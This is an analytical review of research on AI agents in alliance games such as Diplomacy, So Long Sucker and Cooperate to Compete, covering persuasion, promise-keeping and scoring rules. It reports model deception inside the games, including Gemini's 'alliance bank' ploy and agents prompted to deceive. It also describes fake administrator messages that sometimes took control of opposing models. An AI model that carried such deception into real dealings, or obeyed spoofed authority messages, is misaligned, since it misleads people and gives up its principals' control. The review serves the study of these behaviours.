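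People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are weak evidence of deception. When experts checked a sample that included 289 messages people had marked as lies, they agreed that only five of them were lies.

People also reported lying more to Cicero than to one another. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by the total number of messages people sent. Dividing by the number sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still clear difference. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to Cicero because they believed it did not hold grudges. If so, Cicero had the same weakness as the agents that never punished a broken contract.

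Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if people had played equally well. The 20 wins are good evidence that it was stronger, but its margin over equal play is smaller than the win rate suggests. Its advantage also varied by country. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 supply centres at the end of the game and people averaged 1.0, while as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

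To find out whether talk contributed to this strength, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were either ordinary English, only statements about moves, or random messages from old games. Copies that sent only statements about moves did best, gaining 0.2 more centres than those that sent random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres.

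This supports their conclusion that Cicero won mainly through tactics. Jonathan May, one of the team, says more bluntly in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". But copies of Cicero share a planner and can predict one another well without talking. Among people, a player who sent random messages would probably lose allies quickly. Kramár's negotiators did gain a lot from communicating with agents of the same type, but their first contracts were binding and specified both players' orders exactly.

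The persuasion rates may also understate what Cicero achieved. It suggests orders that it already rates as plausible for the recipient, and if the recipient was planning them anyway, the suggestion cannot count as a success. People could identify Cicero fairly reliably by the end of a game, so some may have ignored its advice because it came from a program.

### How people and language models negotiate

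A low persuasion rate does not show what a negotiator is doing wrong. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in players' messages: discussing moves, giving reasons, sharing information about other players, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts. They chose the model and its instructions by comparing its labels with those of three experts on 128 messages, then applied it to 4,000 games between people.

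Players who used any of the tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was 0.24 for discussing moves, 0.20 for building rapport and 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts, with the others in between. Part of the reason is that successful players talk more. When Li and colleagues accounted for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, but reassurance, giving reasons and sharing information were associated with smaller ones.

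The tactics predicted with about 61% accuracy whether a player would gain centres, compared with 50% for guessing. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres. Among players with five centres, for example, winners averaged 20.0 tactics and losers 12.5. These results don't show that the talk caused the success, since a player with a reliable ally has more to discuss and a better chance of taking territory.

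Li and colleagues then took 1,000 negotiations from these games and had three small language models write one player's next message. The largest, Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people's mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate a reasoning model was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts less than people did. They often talked about partnership in general terms, and used words associated with commitment, authority and social ties about 1.4 to 2 times as often as people did, but they rarely joked, teased or admitted to being unsure.

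Training the models on 18,420 human messages from turns in which players gained centres brought their tactics somewhat closer to people's. The change was largest in rapport, compliments and apologies. The models never played a game, so the experiment could not test whether more human-like messages win more allies. The models also learned only how successful players talk, and a player who builds rapport may be planning either to keep the alliance or to break it.

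## Language models in games of shifting alliances

Cicero needed a planner built for Diplomacy and millions of messages from human games. Since at least 2023, researchers have also put ordinary language models into multi-player games without special training or a separate planner. On each turn, the model receives a text description of the rules, the position and the play so far. It usually writes private reasoning, then picks an action or sends a message.

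A language model agent normally doesn't search a game tree or calculate payoff vectors. With max^n or Socially Oriented Search, researchers can read the assumption about the other players directly from the algorithm. A language model's opponent model is at most a few sentences in its notes, such as a guess that another player will attack next turn, and its move may not follow from them. Researchers therefore have to judge from its play how well it understands the other players. This is difficult because a model can also lose by mishandling the rules or win because of a hint in its instructions.

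Four tests between them cover a range of games and models:

| Game | Players | Talk between players | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | 7 | private or public | o3, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 (mid-2025) |
| So Long Sucker | 4 | yes | Gemini 3 Flash (late 2025) |
| Cooperate to Compete | 4 | private, in pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash Lite (early 2026) |
| Cattle Trade | 4 | none | GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (early 2026) |

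### Coping with the rules

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets any language model play the version of Diplomacy in which players talk to each other. For each unit, the software lists the legal orders, nearby enemies and nearby supply centres. The model also keeps a private diary and labels its relationship with every rival on a five-point scale from enemy (−2) to ally (2). These labels are somewhat like the model's own row of a social-range matrix.

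The tested model always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. It played 20 games, each ending by 1925. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of orders. The model's score was the number of years it survived, counted from 1900, plus its supply centres, plus a bonus for winning early. A model that reached 1925 with ten centres would score 35.

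The model o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, and a small Gemma model had the lowest, 29.4. Surviving to the end is worth 25 points, so o3 earned about 16 points beyond that and Gemma about 4. The six best models scored between 38.1 and 41.2, with errors of about three points each, so the test cannot rank them. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

This clumsiness makes the models' broken promises hard to interpret. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the promises that four models made in eight games each and check them against the models' next orders. The models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. Depending on the model, they broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral.

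Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep the promises that require little sacrifice. But a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a support order has to match another player's move exactly, and these models often got support orders wrong. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the figures include mistakes as well as betrayals.

Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), a public account of early games, reported that the most successful models learned to lie and betray. The later scores provide little support for this claim. Of the four models checked for broken promises, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest and Kimi K2 the most, but their scores were similar, at 39.5 and 40.6 respectively.

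Duffy and colleagues also replayed single turns many times to find out which descriptions of the game helped Devstral-Small give successful orders. Repeating the list of legal moves and adding examples of support orders both helped. So did removing the record of earlier orders, even though that record is some of the best evidence of how the other players behave.

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) compares language models with simple hand-written programs in a card game where four players collect sets of four matching animals. A player's final score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets with a total value of 1,250 score 3,750, more than the 3,600 for two sets with a total value of 1,800.

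Players buy animals at auction or challenge a rival who holds the same kind of animal. The challenger offers money cards face down. The rival can take the money unseen and hand over the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case the larger offer wins. Some money cards are worth nothing, which lets players bluff.

Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven cheap models, all at low reasoning effort, and three programs. The best program, TrackerAgent, records all public events, estimates how much money each rival has left, and bids just above what a rival can afford. In the 98 games used for the main ranking, Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9% of the games it played, TrackerAgent 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 44.9%. TrackerAgent ranked above six of the seven models. When a single model played against three programs, four of the models each won less than 15% of their games, compared with an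 equal share of 25%.

The weaker models made some mistakes unrelated to psychology, such as bidding more money than they had, which none of the programs ever did. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite once had no money but challenged a rival anyway, and lost to the smallest possible counteroffer. DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. Müller and Müller point out that this might have been deliberate, and that the programs also often outbid themselves because of how the auctions end.

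TrackerAgent models what its rivals can afford rather than whom they want to help. This is a bookkeeping task, in which a program with exact arithmetic has an advantage over a language model that reads the game as text. Gemini 3 Flash also seemed to take rivals' money into account. In the game records, it made worthless offers to rivals who had no money to counter with, and offered 500 or more to rich rivals competing for valuable animals.

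An agent's bluffing rate is a poor guide to its skill. An earlier workshop version of *CATTLE TRADE*, which covered six models and 33 games, found that pure bluffing did badly. In the larger study, 27.0% of TrackerAgent's offers were worthless, compared with 8.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and both did well. The game cannot test whether a model can find and keep an ally, because the players cannot talk or make lasting deals.

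### Bargaining with people

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with simpler rules, where talk matters more. It is a reduced version of Risk for four players, with 12 territories. Ten of these form four corner regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement. Each player's secret objective is to hold two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins.

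There are only two diagonals, so any two players want either the same regions or entirely different ones, and at least two of the four must share an objective. A player who works out the others' objectives knows who is a natural partner, at least for a while. But players see only the territories they own or border, and only the actions they take or are targeted by.

On each turn, a player adds troops and may then attack, open a private talk with one opponent, and send up to two extra troops to an opponent's territory. A talk lasts at most eight messages. The game doesn't enforce agreements.

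In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and kept receiving its troops. Yellow then attacked Blue on turn 17 and won.

For the main comparison, 40 students and staff from one university played 82 games, each against three language models. The models came from a pool of six: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini, and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with models in all four seats. Below, "reference agents" refers to the average result for models drawn at random from the pool.

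| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Talks that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Talks that included deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

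One passage in the paper gives people's deal-closing rate as 83.5%, but the introduction and appendix give 73.5%, so the higher figure is probably an error.

People won almost twice as often as the average model and about as often as the best one. They bargained harder, walked away from more talks and rarely promised troops. But this style was not necessary for winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did, even though it promised almost twice as many troops as other players promised it.

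The models' generosity may come partly from their prompt, which included instructions to form alliances and propose deals that would benefit both sides. People received the rules without tactical advice.

O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the evidence supports this well only for the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people (65.4%) and the reference agents (70.2%) could easily be due to chance.

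GPT-5.2 measured deception by reading each talk together with a model's private reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived others more often than the reference agents did, but also kept more of its agreements. A player can do both, for example by hiding its objective while carrying out the attack it promised. So the share of promises kept, which the Diplomacy studies also measured, is an incomplete measure of honesty.

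To test more directly how well the agents model each other, researchers could ask each agent during the game which objective each rival has, then check the answers against the real objectives.

### What a sentence in the prompt can change

O'Neill and colleagues next changed how one of the four agents negotiated and kept the other three the same. They tested each change on 162 starting positions. One change barred the agent from talks, and each of the other changes added a short piece of advice to its prompt.

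| Change | Games won | Talks with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – |
| Stay with one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Propose deals in your own favour | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

Barring an agent from talks cut its wins from 36 games to 20. The other three players could still negotiate with one another, so the drop measures how much it hurts an agent to be left out of their deals. It does not show that the agent is normally persuasive, because even a clumsy negotiator can agree to a truce. The smaller drop for the agent with a single partner could be due to chance.

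Duffy and colleagues tested o3 and Kimi K2 in Diplomacy with talk and with talk removed for all players. o3 outscored Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points with talk, but by 3.1 without it. Since o3 had also stayed on better terms with its rivals, the researchers suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from friends. Each test had only 20 games, so the change in the lead might be noise.

The three prompts meant to improve play in Cooperate to Compete raised the number of games won from 36 to between 50 and 53. Taken separately, each gain would have a probability between 1.7% and 4.1% of occurring by chance. But testing three prompts makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gain by chance, so the evidence is moderate.

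The prompt to deceive raised measured deception from 21.1% to 83.0%. Part of the rise may come from how the agent described its plans, because an agent told to deceive will probably mention deception in its private reasoning, which GPT-5.2 then read. The agent still kept 62.2% of its agreements.

If these gains are real, the models could already bargain harder and mislead others more effectively, but did not do so unless told to. The 22.2% is therefore the result for a mixture of models under one particular set of instructions. It is also unclear what would happen if all four players received the same advice. They could not all win more often, and agents that expect deception might stop making deals.

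Prompts made an even larger difference in Diplomacy, where models wasted many turns by ordering units to stay where they were. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, gave such orders 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues made the instructions increasingly aggressive, eventually telling models that they would never win by holding still, and the figure fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning 3 games out of 10 to 9 out of 10. The new instructions mostly told it to attack, so the improvement is weak evidence that it understood the other players better.

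Duffy and colleagues also examined what makes one model change its attitude to another. They set up a position in which all six rivals, played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships by a specified method. An attempt succeeded if a rival stopped labelling Turkey an enemy after one negotiation phase.

Lies succeeded 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness hardly ever worked. The most effective method, at 31%, was a message that pretended to be from an administrator and ordered the recipient to obey. A model that follows such an order is treating a rival's message as an instruction from outside the game. Success with this method shows a weakness in the recipient and requires no insight into what the recipient wants. The experiment also measured only how rivals labeled Turkey, so a rival that stopped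 calling it an enemy might still have attacked it.

### The same model in different company

An agent that models others should treat different opponents differently. Tests with So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, offer some evidence of this. Each of four players starts with chips of one colour, and players take turns adding a chip to a pile. When someone plays a chip on top of another of the same colour, the owner of that colour captures the pile, removes one of its chips from the game and keeps the rest. Players can later use captured chips or give them away. A player who has no chips when their turn comes is out, unless someone gives them one. Everyone needs help, but only the last player left wins, so every alliance must end.

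*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) describes games among Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Which model did best depended on how many chips each player started with. These are the win rates on the same website's benchmark page, *SLS-Bench v1*:

| Starting chips | Games | GPT-OSS | Gemini | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | 67% | 9% | 19% | 5% |
| 5 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
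| 7 | 10 | 20% | 70% | 0% | 10% |

According to the first article, Gemini won 90% of the longest games and GPT-OSS won 10%, but the later pages give 70% and 20%. There were only ten of these games, so the figures differ by two wins for Gemini and one for GPT-OSS. Even seven wins out of ten is far better than Gemini's four out of 43 in short games, so the reversal between short and long games is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

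The website also gives two totals for the games between models, 162 and 146. The difference, 16, is the number of games Gemini played against copies of itself, so the larger total may include those games.

Gemini's best-known tactic was the "alliance bank". It offered to hold another player's chips in what it called a bank for their alliance, and promised to return them once the board was clear. Later it announced that the bank had closed, and kept the chips. The bank's name and rules made this look like ordinary procedure.

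Gemini never mentioned a bank in its 16 games against copies of itself. It instead mentioned a "rotation", in which players would take turns fairly, 377 times, compared with 12 in games against other models. The articles conclude that Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate and exploits weaker ones.

The model's behaviour clearly changed depending on the other players, but this doesn't show that it judged their strength. Four copies of a model tend to make similar proposals, so they can easily agree on a rotation and keep repeating the word. A better test would change how well the opponents play without changing how they write. The articles also report that each copy won about 25% of these games, but four copies of the same model must average 25% whether or not they cooperate.

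The counts of deceptive behaviour are rough as well. One measure counts "gaslighting" phrases such as "as promised" and "look at the board", which an honest player might also use. According to the first article, GPT-OSS never used the private reasoning tool, but another results page on the website, *Deception Scales*, lists nine cases in which the model's private reasoning contradicted its messages.

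### One person against three models

In January and February 2026, the website let visitors play So Long Sucker against three models. A second article titled *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that people won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88.4%. The models won the other 70, so each model's seat won about 3.9% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7%. (The article's overall total of 698 games does not fit with 605 games against people and 146 between models, which make 751.)

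The people who finished may not be typical of those who started. Visitors left 2,900 games after playing at least one turn. According to the article, they were not quitting because they were losing, since only 0.7% of them had been eliminated. But players can often tell they are losing well before they are eliminated, and 98.1% of these games ended before anyone was. The real win rate could therefore be lower than 88.4%.

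The article's main explanation is that the models fought each other. When a model captured a pile and removed a chip, the chip belonged to another model 86% of the time and to the person 14% of the time. Two of a model's three rivals were also models, so random choices would remove another model's chip about 67% of the time if every colour were equally available. The models therefore seem to have attacked the person less often than random choices would, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the 86% suggests. If so, they had the same problem as Ann and Ben, who each leave it to the other to attack Cleo.

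The evidence is weaker for a second explanation, that Qwen3 did better than the other models because people ignored it. Of the chips that people removed, 3.9% were Qwen3's and 51.1% were Kimi K2's, but most of that difference is because Qwen3 filled only about 6% of the models' seats and Kimi K2 filled about half.

In 12 games, people tried to take control of the models with fake commands, but none of the models obeyed. Mistral-Small had often obeyed a similar command in the Diplomacy experiment, so resistance to this trick evidently depends on the model or the wording. An agent that wins by using the trick against one opponent may therefore fail against another.

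The evidence is too mixed to support the second article's conclusion that the models' deception works on other models but not yet on people. Gemini's 70% came from games with seven chips against three particular models, while the games against people had different line-ups, and *SLS-Bench v1* describes the data as opportunistic. In Cooperate to Compete, people won 41.5% of games against a pool that included stronger models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as people did from the same positions. The choice of game and models can affect the results as much as whether the opponent is human.

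### Newer models and secret teams

More recent models have improved quickly at games that require persuasion. *Agent Island* ranks 49 models over 999 games in which agents cooperate, argue and compete for a single win, and GPT-5.5 has a clear lead. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) describes 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower played by models from late 2026. The game has fixed teams, one good and one secretly evil, that try to eliminate each other. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the evil team's leader, the Demon, kills someone.

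Each team consisted of copies of a single model. Patel estimates from the ratings that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would beat Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, in about 92% of games.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to have a good role that helps identify evil players. An evil teammate then privately suggested that the Demon accuse it, because its death would do the team little harm. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them used a special power to confirm that it had been evil. This made the Demon look honest, and the good players trusted it until the evil team won.

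The plan depended on predicting what the good players would conclude from a true piece of evidence. That is stronger evidence of modelling other players' beliefs than a win rate. However, Patel chose the game because it was impressive, and the game cannot show how often models manage such plans. The two evil players were also copies of one model, which may have helped them coordinate.

As in other games with fixed teams, evil players don't have to worry that a teammate will betray them. Good players have to work out which side each person is on, but not when someone will change sides.

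## How the scoring rule decides whether cooperation pays

Without fixed teams, players change sides when it improves their result, and what counts as a better result depends on the scoring rule. In the same Diplomacy position, a player can have reason to cooperate with a neighbour under one scoring rule and attack that neighbour under another.

### A player who can no longer win

The game's inventor, Allan Calhamer, in *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974), describes a postal game in which the last three players held 17, 11 and 6 supply centres. Call them Ann, Ben and Cleo. Ann needs one more centre to win. Ben has little hope of winning, but he can give Ann a centre and end the game at 18–10–6, or he can help Cleo hold Ann at 17 until all three agree to a draw. His result depends on the rule:

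| Scoring rule | Ben lets Ann win | Ben and Cleo force a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Only a win counts | 0 | 0 |
| Survivors share a draw equally | 0 | 1/3 |
| Places, by number of centres | second, for certain | second, if he stays ahead of Cleo |
| Share of all centres at the end | 0.29 | 0.32 |

If only a win counts, Ben is a kingmaker whose own score doesn't depend on what he does. Diplomacy's rules let survivors share a draw equally, which gives him a strong reason to help Cleo. In the real game, the player with 11 centres cared only about wins and draws. The player with 6 would have settled for second place but couldn't reach it, because attacking Ben's counterpart would have let the leader win at once. The two players therefore worked together and got a draw.

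Scoring by place reverses Ben's incentive. Ann can promise him second place in return for his help. *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* points out that she will keep the promise because doing so takes nothing away from her own success. Ann and Ben can therefore form an honest and stable alliance at Cleo's expense.

Scoring by centres can have the same effect. The website webDiplomacy used to divide the points in proportion to centres after a win but equally after a draw. In a 2022 forum thread, *Moderate scoring systems*, one player recalls that anyone with more than the average number of centres therefore wanted somebody to win. Suppose four players hold 17, 10, 4 and 3 centres. The second player gets 1/4 of the points from a draw, but 10/34, or 0.29, if the leader takes the winning centre from the third or fourth player. The site dropped the rule because too many players were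 helping a rival to win in exchange for centres.

Players do not always care about the official score. *Diplomacy and Game Theory* gives the standard order of preference as a win, then a two-way draw, then a three-way draw and so on. It adds that someone with a different order can be perfectly rational and still make everyone else's predictions wrong. For example, Ann may know Ben's tactics well but still misjudge him because she is wrong about which result he wants.

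### An ending with 12, 12 and 10 centres

Tournaments and websites often use one of two rules for draws. Under draw-size scoring, the survivors share the points equally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player with *C* centres gets

*C*² / (sum of the squares of all the players' centres)

An outright winner takes everything under both rules. Suppose Ann and Ben have 12 centres each, Cleo has 10, and the three agree to a draw. An equal draw gives each of them 1/3. Sum-of-squares divides the square of each player's centre count by the total of the squares, 144 + 144 + 100 = 388, so Ann and Ben get 0.37 each and Cleo gets 0.26. The table shows what happens if the position changes before the draw, with the players in the same order.

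| Centres | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 |
| 13, 11, 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.43, 0.31, 0.26 |
| 13, 12, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.43, 0.37, 0.21 |
| 17, 17, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

Under draw-size scoring, Ann gains nothing by taking a single centre from Ben unless it leads to a win or an elimination. Two players are tempted to eliminate the third, though, because that raises each of their shares from 1/3 to 1/2. Players call this draw-whittling. According to *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series of articles on Diplomacy tournaments, the rule also makes games cautious, because players rarely break an alliance to try for a win. Calhamer saw no easy way to adjust the rule. If a draw is worth more, players may aim for one from the start, and if it is worth less, they have less reason to unite against a leader.

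Sum-of-squares scoring gives Ann a reason to stab Ben on the last turn, because one extra centre raises her score by about six percentage points even if she has no chance of winning. When a tournament ends its games at a fixed date, every player knows which turn is the last, and the final year can become a scramble for centres.

The two rules also reward different treatment of small players. With a fourth player, Dan, Ann might have 12 centres, Ben 11, Cleo 10 and Dan 1. If Cleo captures Dan's last centre, Ann's draw-size score rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but her sum-of-squares score falls from 0.39 to 0.37. Ann should therefore welcome the attack under the draw-size rule but defend Dan under the sum-of-squares rule. For a given number of centres, a player's sum-of-squares score is highest when the rivals are evenly matched, so the player benefits from keeping them divided.

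Under sum-of-squares scoring, Dan would get only 0.003 from a draw, compared with 1/4 under equal shares, so he has almost no reason to keep fighting. Calhamer defends equal shares partly because if the smallest players give up, their collapse may let the leader win.

Research on Diplomacy programs mostly uses sum-of-squares scoring. Jacob and colleagues note that earlier work on SearchBot and DORA used it, and *DipLLM* (2025), which trains a language model to play, uses it too. *Richelieu* (2024) instead uses a tournament system in which a winner gets 93 points and everyone else gets 1. In a draw, the player with the most centres gets 37 points, so a single centre can decide who receives them.

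The reward during training can favour betrayal even more directly. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), the self-play version of DipNet learned from the average of two rewards, one for the final result and one that added a point for every centre gained and subtracted one for every centre lost. Taking an undefended centre from an ally therefore earned an immediate reward, whatever the effect on the alliance. If an agent trained this way betrays its allies, the reward may be a better explanation than a failure to understand them.

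### Gains at someone else's expense

Draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring both divide a fixed total, so an alliance can gain only what the other players lose. If Ben and Cleo stop Ann from winning and force an equal three-way draw, they each score 1/3 instead of 0, and Ann's score falls from 1 to 1/3.

Their cooperation is still an achievement. Calhamer describes players who have fought each other all game and must now form a single line, often with their units in the wrong places, while exposing their territory to each other. But the three payoffs add up to 1, as they would have if Ann had won, so you can't tell from total welfare alone whether anyone cooperated.

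In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary Diplomacy is a poor test of cooperation among all the players, because no agreement can leave all seven better off and no failed negotiation can leave all seven worse off. They also expect skilled players to put much of their effort into deceiving others and forming alliances against them.

A different scoring rule can remove the fixed total without changing the moves. Mukobi and colleagues consider ending the game on a set date and giving each player, for example, the square root of their number of centres. If Ann takes a centre from Cleo, going from 12 to 13 while Cleo drops from 10 to 9, Ann gains 0.14 and Cleo loses 0.16, so the total score falls. Risky attacks also become less attractive, because losing a centre lowers a player's score by more than gaining one raises it. But the players might occupy the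 neutral centres and then stop moving, which would require little cooperation.

### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi and colleagues' own version keeps the map and the orders but makes three changes:

1. After each winter, every player receives welfare points equal to their supply centres minus their units.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years.
3. Each player tries to collect as many welfare points as possible, and nobody wins.

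A player with five centres earns nothing that year if they have five units and five points if they have none, but without units they cannot defend the centres. If Ann and Ben each disband a unit on their shared border, they each gain one point a year and nobody else loses any. If only Ann disbands hers, Ben may prefer to keep his and take her centres.

On a simplified board with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues proved that peaceful disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium. Every player takes one neutral centre, all players disband their units in an agreed year, and if anyone breaks the agreement, the others take that player's centres. Disbanding earlier is better for everyone, but it works only if the others can rearm and punish a cheat together. The agreement fails if the chosen year is two years before the last, because a cheat can then seize undefended centres and the others have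 too little time to respond.

Players who disarm still have to agree on who gets what. When two players border the same neutral centre, the first takes it in one efficient equilibrium and the second takes it in another. Both may suffer if they can't agree on which equilibrium to play.

To measure welfare, Mukobi and colleagues multiply the seven players' average points per year together and take the seventh root. This figure, the root Nash welfare, is higher when players score more and when their scores are more equal. With two players whose averages add up to 8, scores of 4 and 4 give √16 = 4, while 7 and 1 give √7, or about 2.6. The best possible result is about 4.8, which requires six players to take five centres each, the seventh to take four, and all seven to disband all their units in the first year.

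Their second measure, exploitability, is how much a player gains by exploiting the others instead of cooperating. The exploiter first behaves like an ordinary GPT-4 player. Once the others have only ten units left in total, or after three years, it switches to conquest, using a program that Anthony and colleagues had trained for no-press Diplomacy. When it has more than ten centres, or when two years remain, it disarms and collects welfare points.

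The experiments used models from 2023. Each model played five ten-year games, with copies of it in all seven seats. GPT-4 had the highest welfare, and both GPT-4 and Claude 2 did better than random play. Many of the other agents did about as well as random play or worse. Since a player can earn points just by failing to build units, a moderate welfare score is weak evidence of cooperation.

Even a single exploiter gained by taking advantage of the GPT-4 players. They disarmed next to plainly aggressive neighbours, did not organise a joint defence, and still believed the exploiter's motives were peaceful long after it had attacked. Each exploiter line-up played only one game, so the size of the exploiter's gain is uncertain. But the records show that the GPT-4 players' high welfare depended on having equally peaceful neighbours.

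Agents captured each other's centres much less often in Welfare Diplomacy than in ordinary Diplomacy. The new scoring rule is the obvious reason, but the instructions in the prompt also changed. Even in the ordinary game, GPT-4 players fought far less than people typically do.

Tewolde and colleagues cite several studies of simpler games in which models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, whereas Mukobi and colleagues had suspected that larger models might cooperate better. GPT-4's gentle play in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how current models would play.

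*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used Welfare Diplomacy to study translation. Seven copies of a Gemma model played four-year games, with four players writing in English and three in German, French or Arabic. Another model translated between the groups. Meaningful messages produced higher welfare than random messages or no messages.

The choice of translator affected failed orders and clashes between units more than it affected welfare. In 46 messages, for example, the translation turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes (correlation 0.34) but almost the same average welfare (−0.04). Players can therefore misunderstand each other quite often with little effect on the welfare score.

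### Cohabitive games

Some board-game designers want a genre of games in which players can gain together, which they call cohabitive games. Players have partly overlapping goals, and each tries to get a high score regardless of whether anyone else scores higher. The designers argue that most board games rule out serious negotiation because the player with the most points wins. A deal that improves your chance of winning must worsen someone else's, so players learn to treat every offer as a trick. In trade, politics and ordinary life, people with different values often do better by making agreements, and the designers want games that let players practise this when little is at stake.

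In one prototype, the players change a shared landscape and can see one another's goals. Suppose Ann scores a point for every forest and Ben for every field, and each loses a point for every hole. There are three forests, three fields and four holes, so each has a score of −1. They can spend the game turning the same forest into a field and back. Or they can agree to leave each other's land alone and turn two of the holes into forests and two into fields, which gives them 5 points each.

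The agreement is worth six points to each of them if they care about their own scores. If the player with the most points wins, it is worth nothing to either, because they are tied before and after.

In early games without a winner, people could not tell whether they had played well, and scores for different goals were hard to compare. One proposed remedy is a target that players can reach only by cooperating. Experienced players also tend to treat any visible score as a race. Critics add that supporters of the idea underestimate how much players already cooperate in games with a single winner, such as when two players make a deal to stop a third.

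### The case for zero-sum games

Hughes and colleagues value zero-sum games for some of the same features that the designers of cohabitive games dislike. They argue that a game with a winner gives a clear measure of performance, while games without a fixed total payoff have no standard measure, which makes algorithms hard to compare. In Welfare Diplomacy, for example, one agent may produce higher welfare and another may be harder to exploit, and researchers have to decide how much each matters.

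With more than two players, though, a win rate is harder to interpret because it also depends on who the opponents are, as it did for DORA and SearchBot.

A game with joint gains can also have a clear measure if several tables play the same set-up and researchers compare each player with those who had the same role at other tables. Ann then has no reason to hurt Ben, because nobody is comparing her with him.

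Hughes and colleagues also argue that many-player zero-sum games force agents to keep adapting as alliances change. When GPT-4 agents played Welfare Diplomacy with copies of themselves, they faced no such pressure, so they could score well without learning to recognise an enemy.

Adding an exploiter creates that pressure, but the result depends on which exploiter the researchers choose. Mukobi and colleagues first prompted language models to exploit the others, which was much less effective than the conquering program. If they had tested only the prompted models, the same peaceful agents would have looked much safer.

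## What a score says about an agent

The GPT-4 players in Welfare Diplomacy did well among copies of themselves but were easy to exploit when a player set on conquest joined the game. An agent's win rate also depends on its opponents, and replacing one opponent can reverse the ranking of two agents even if neither changes how it plays.

The coin game Matching is a simple example. A player who differs from the other two gets nothing, and those two get 1/2 each. Suppose Ann always shows heads and Ben always shows tails. The third player is either Cleo, who always shows heads, or Dan, who always shows tails.

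| Third player | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Third player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dan | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

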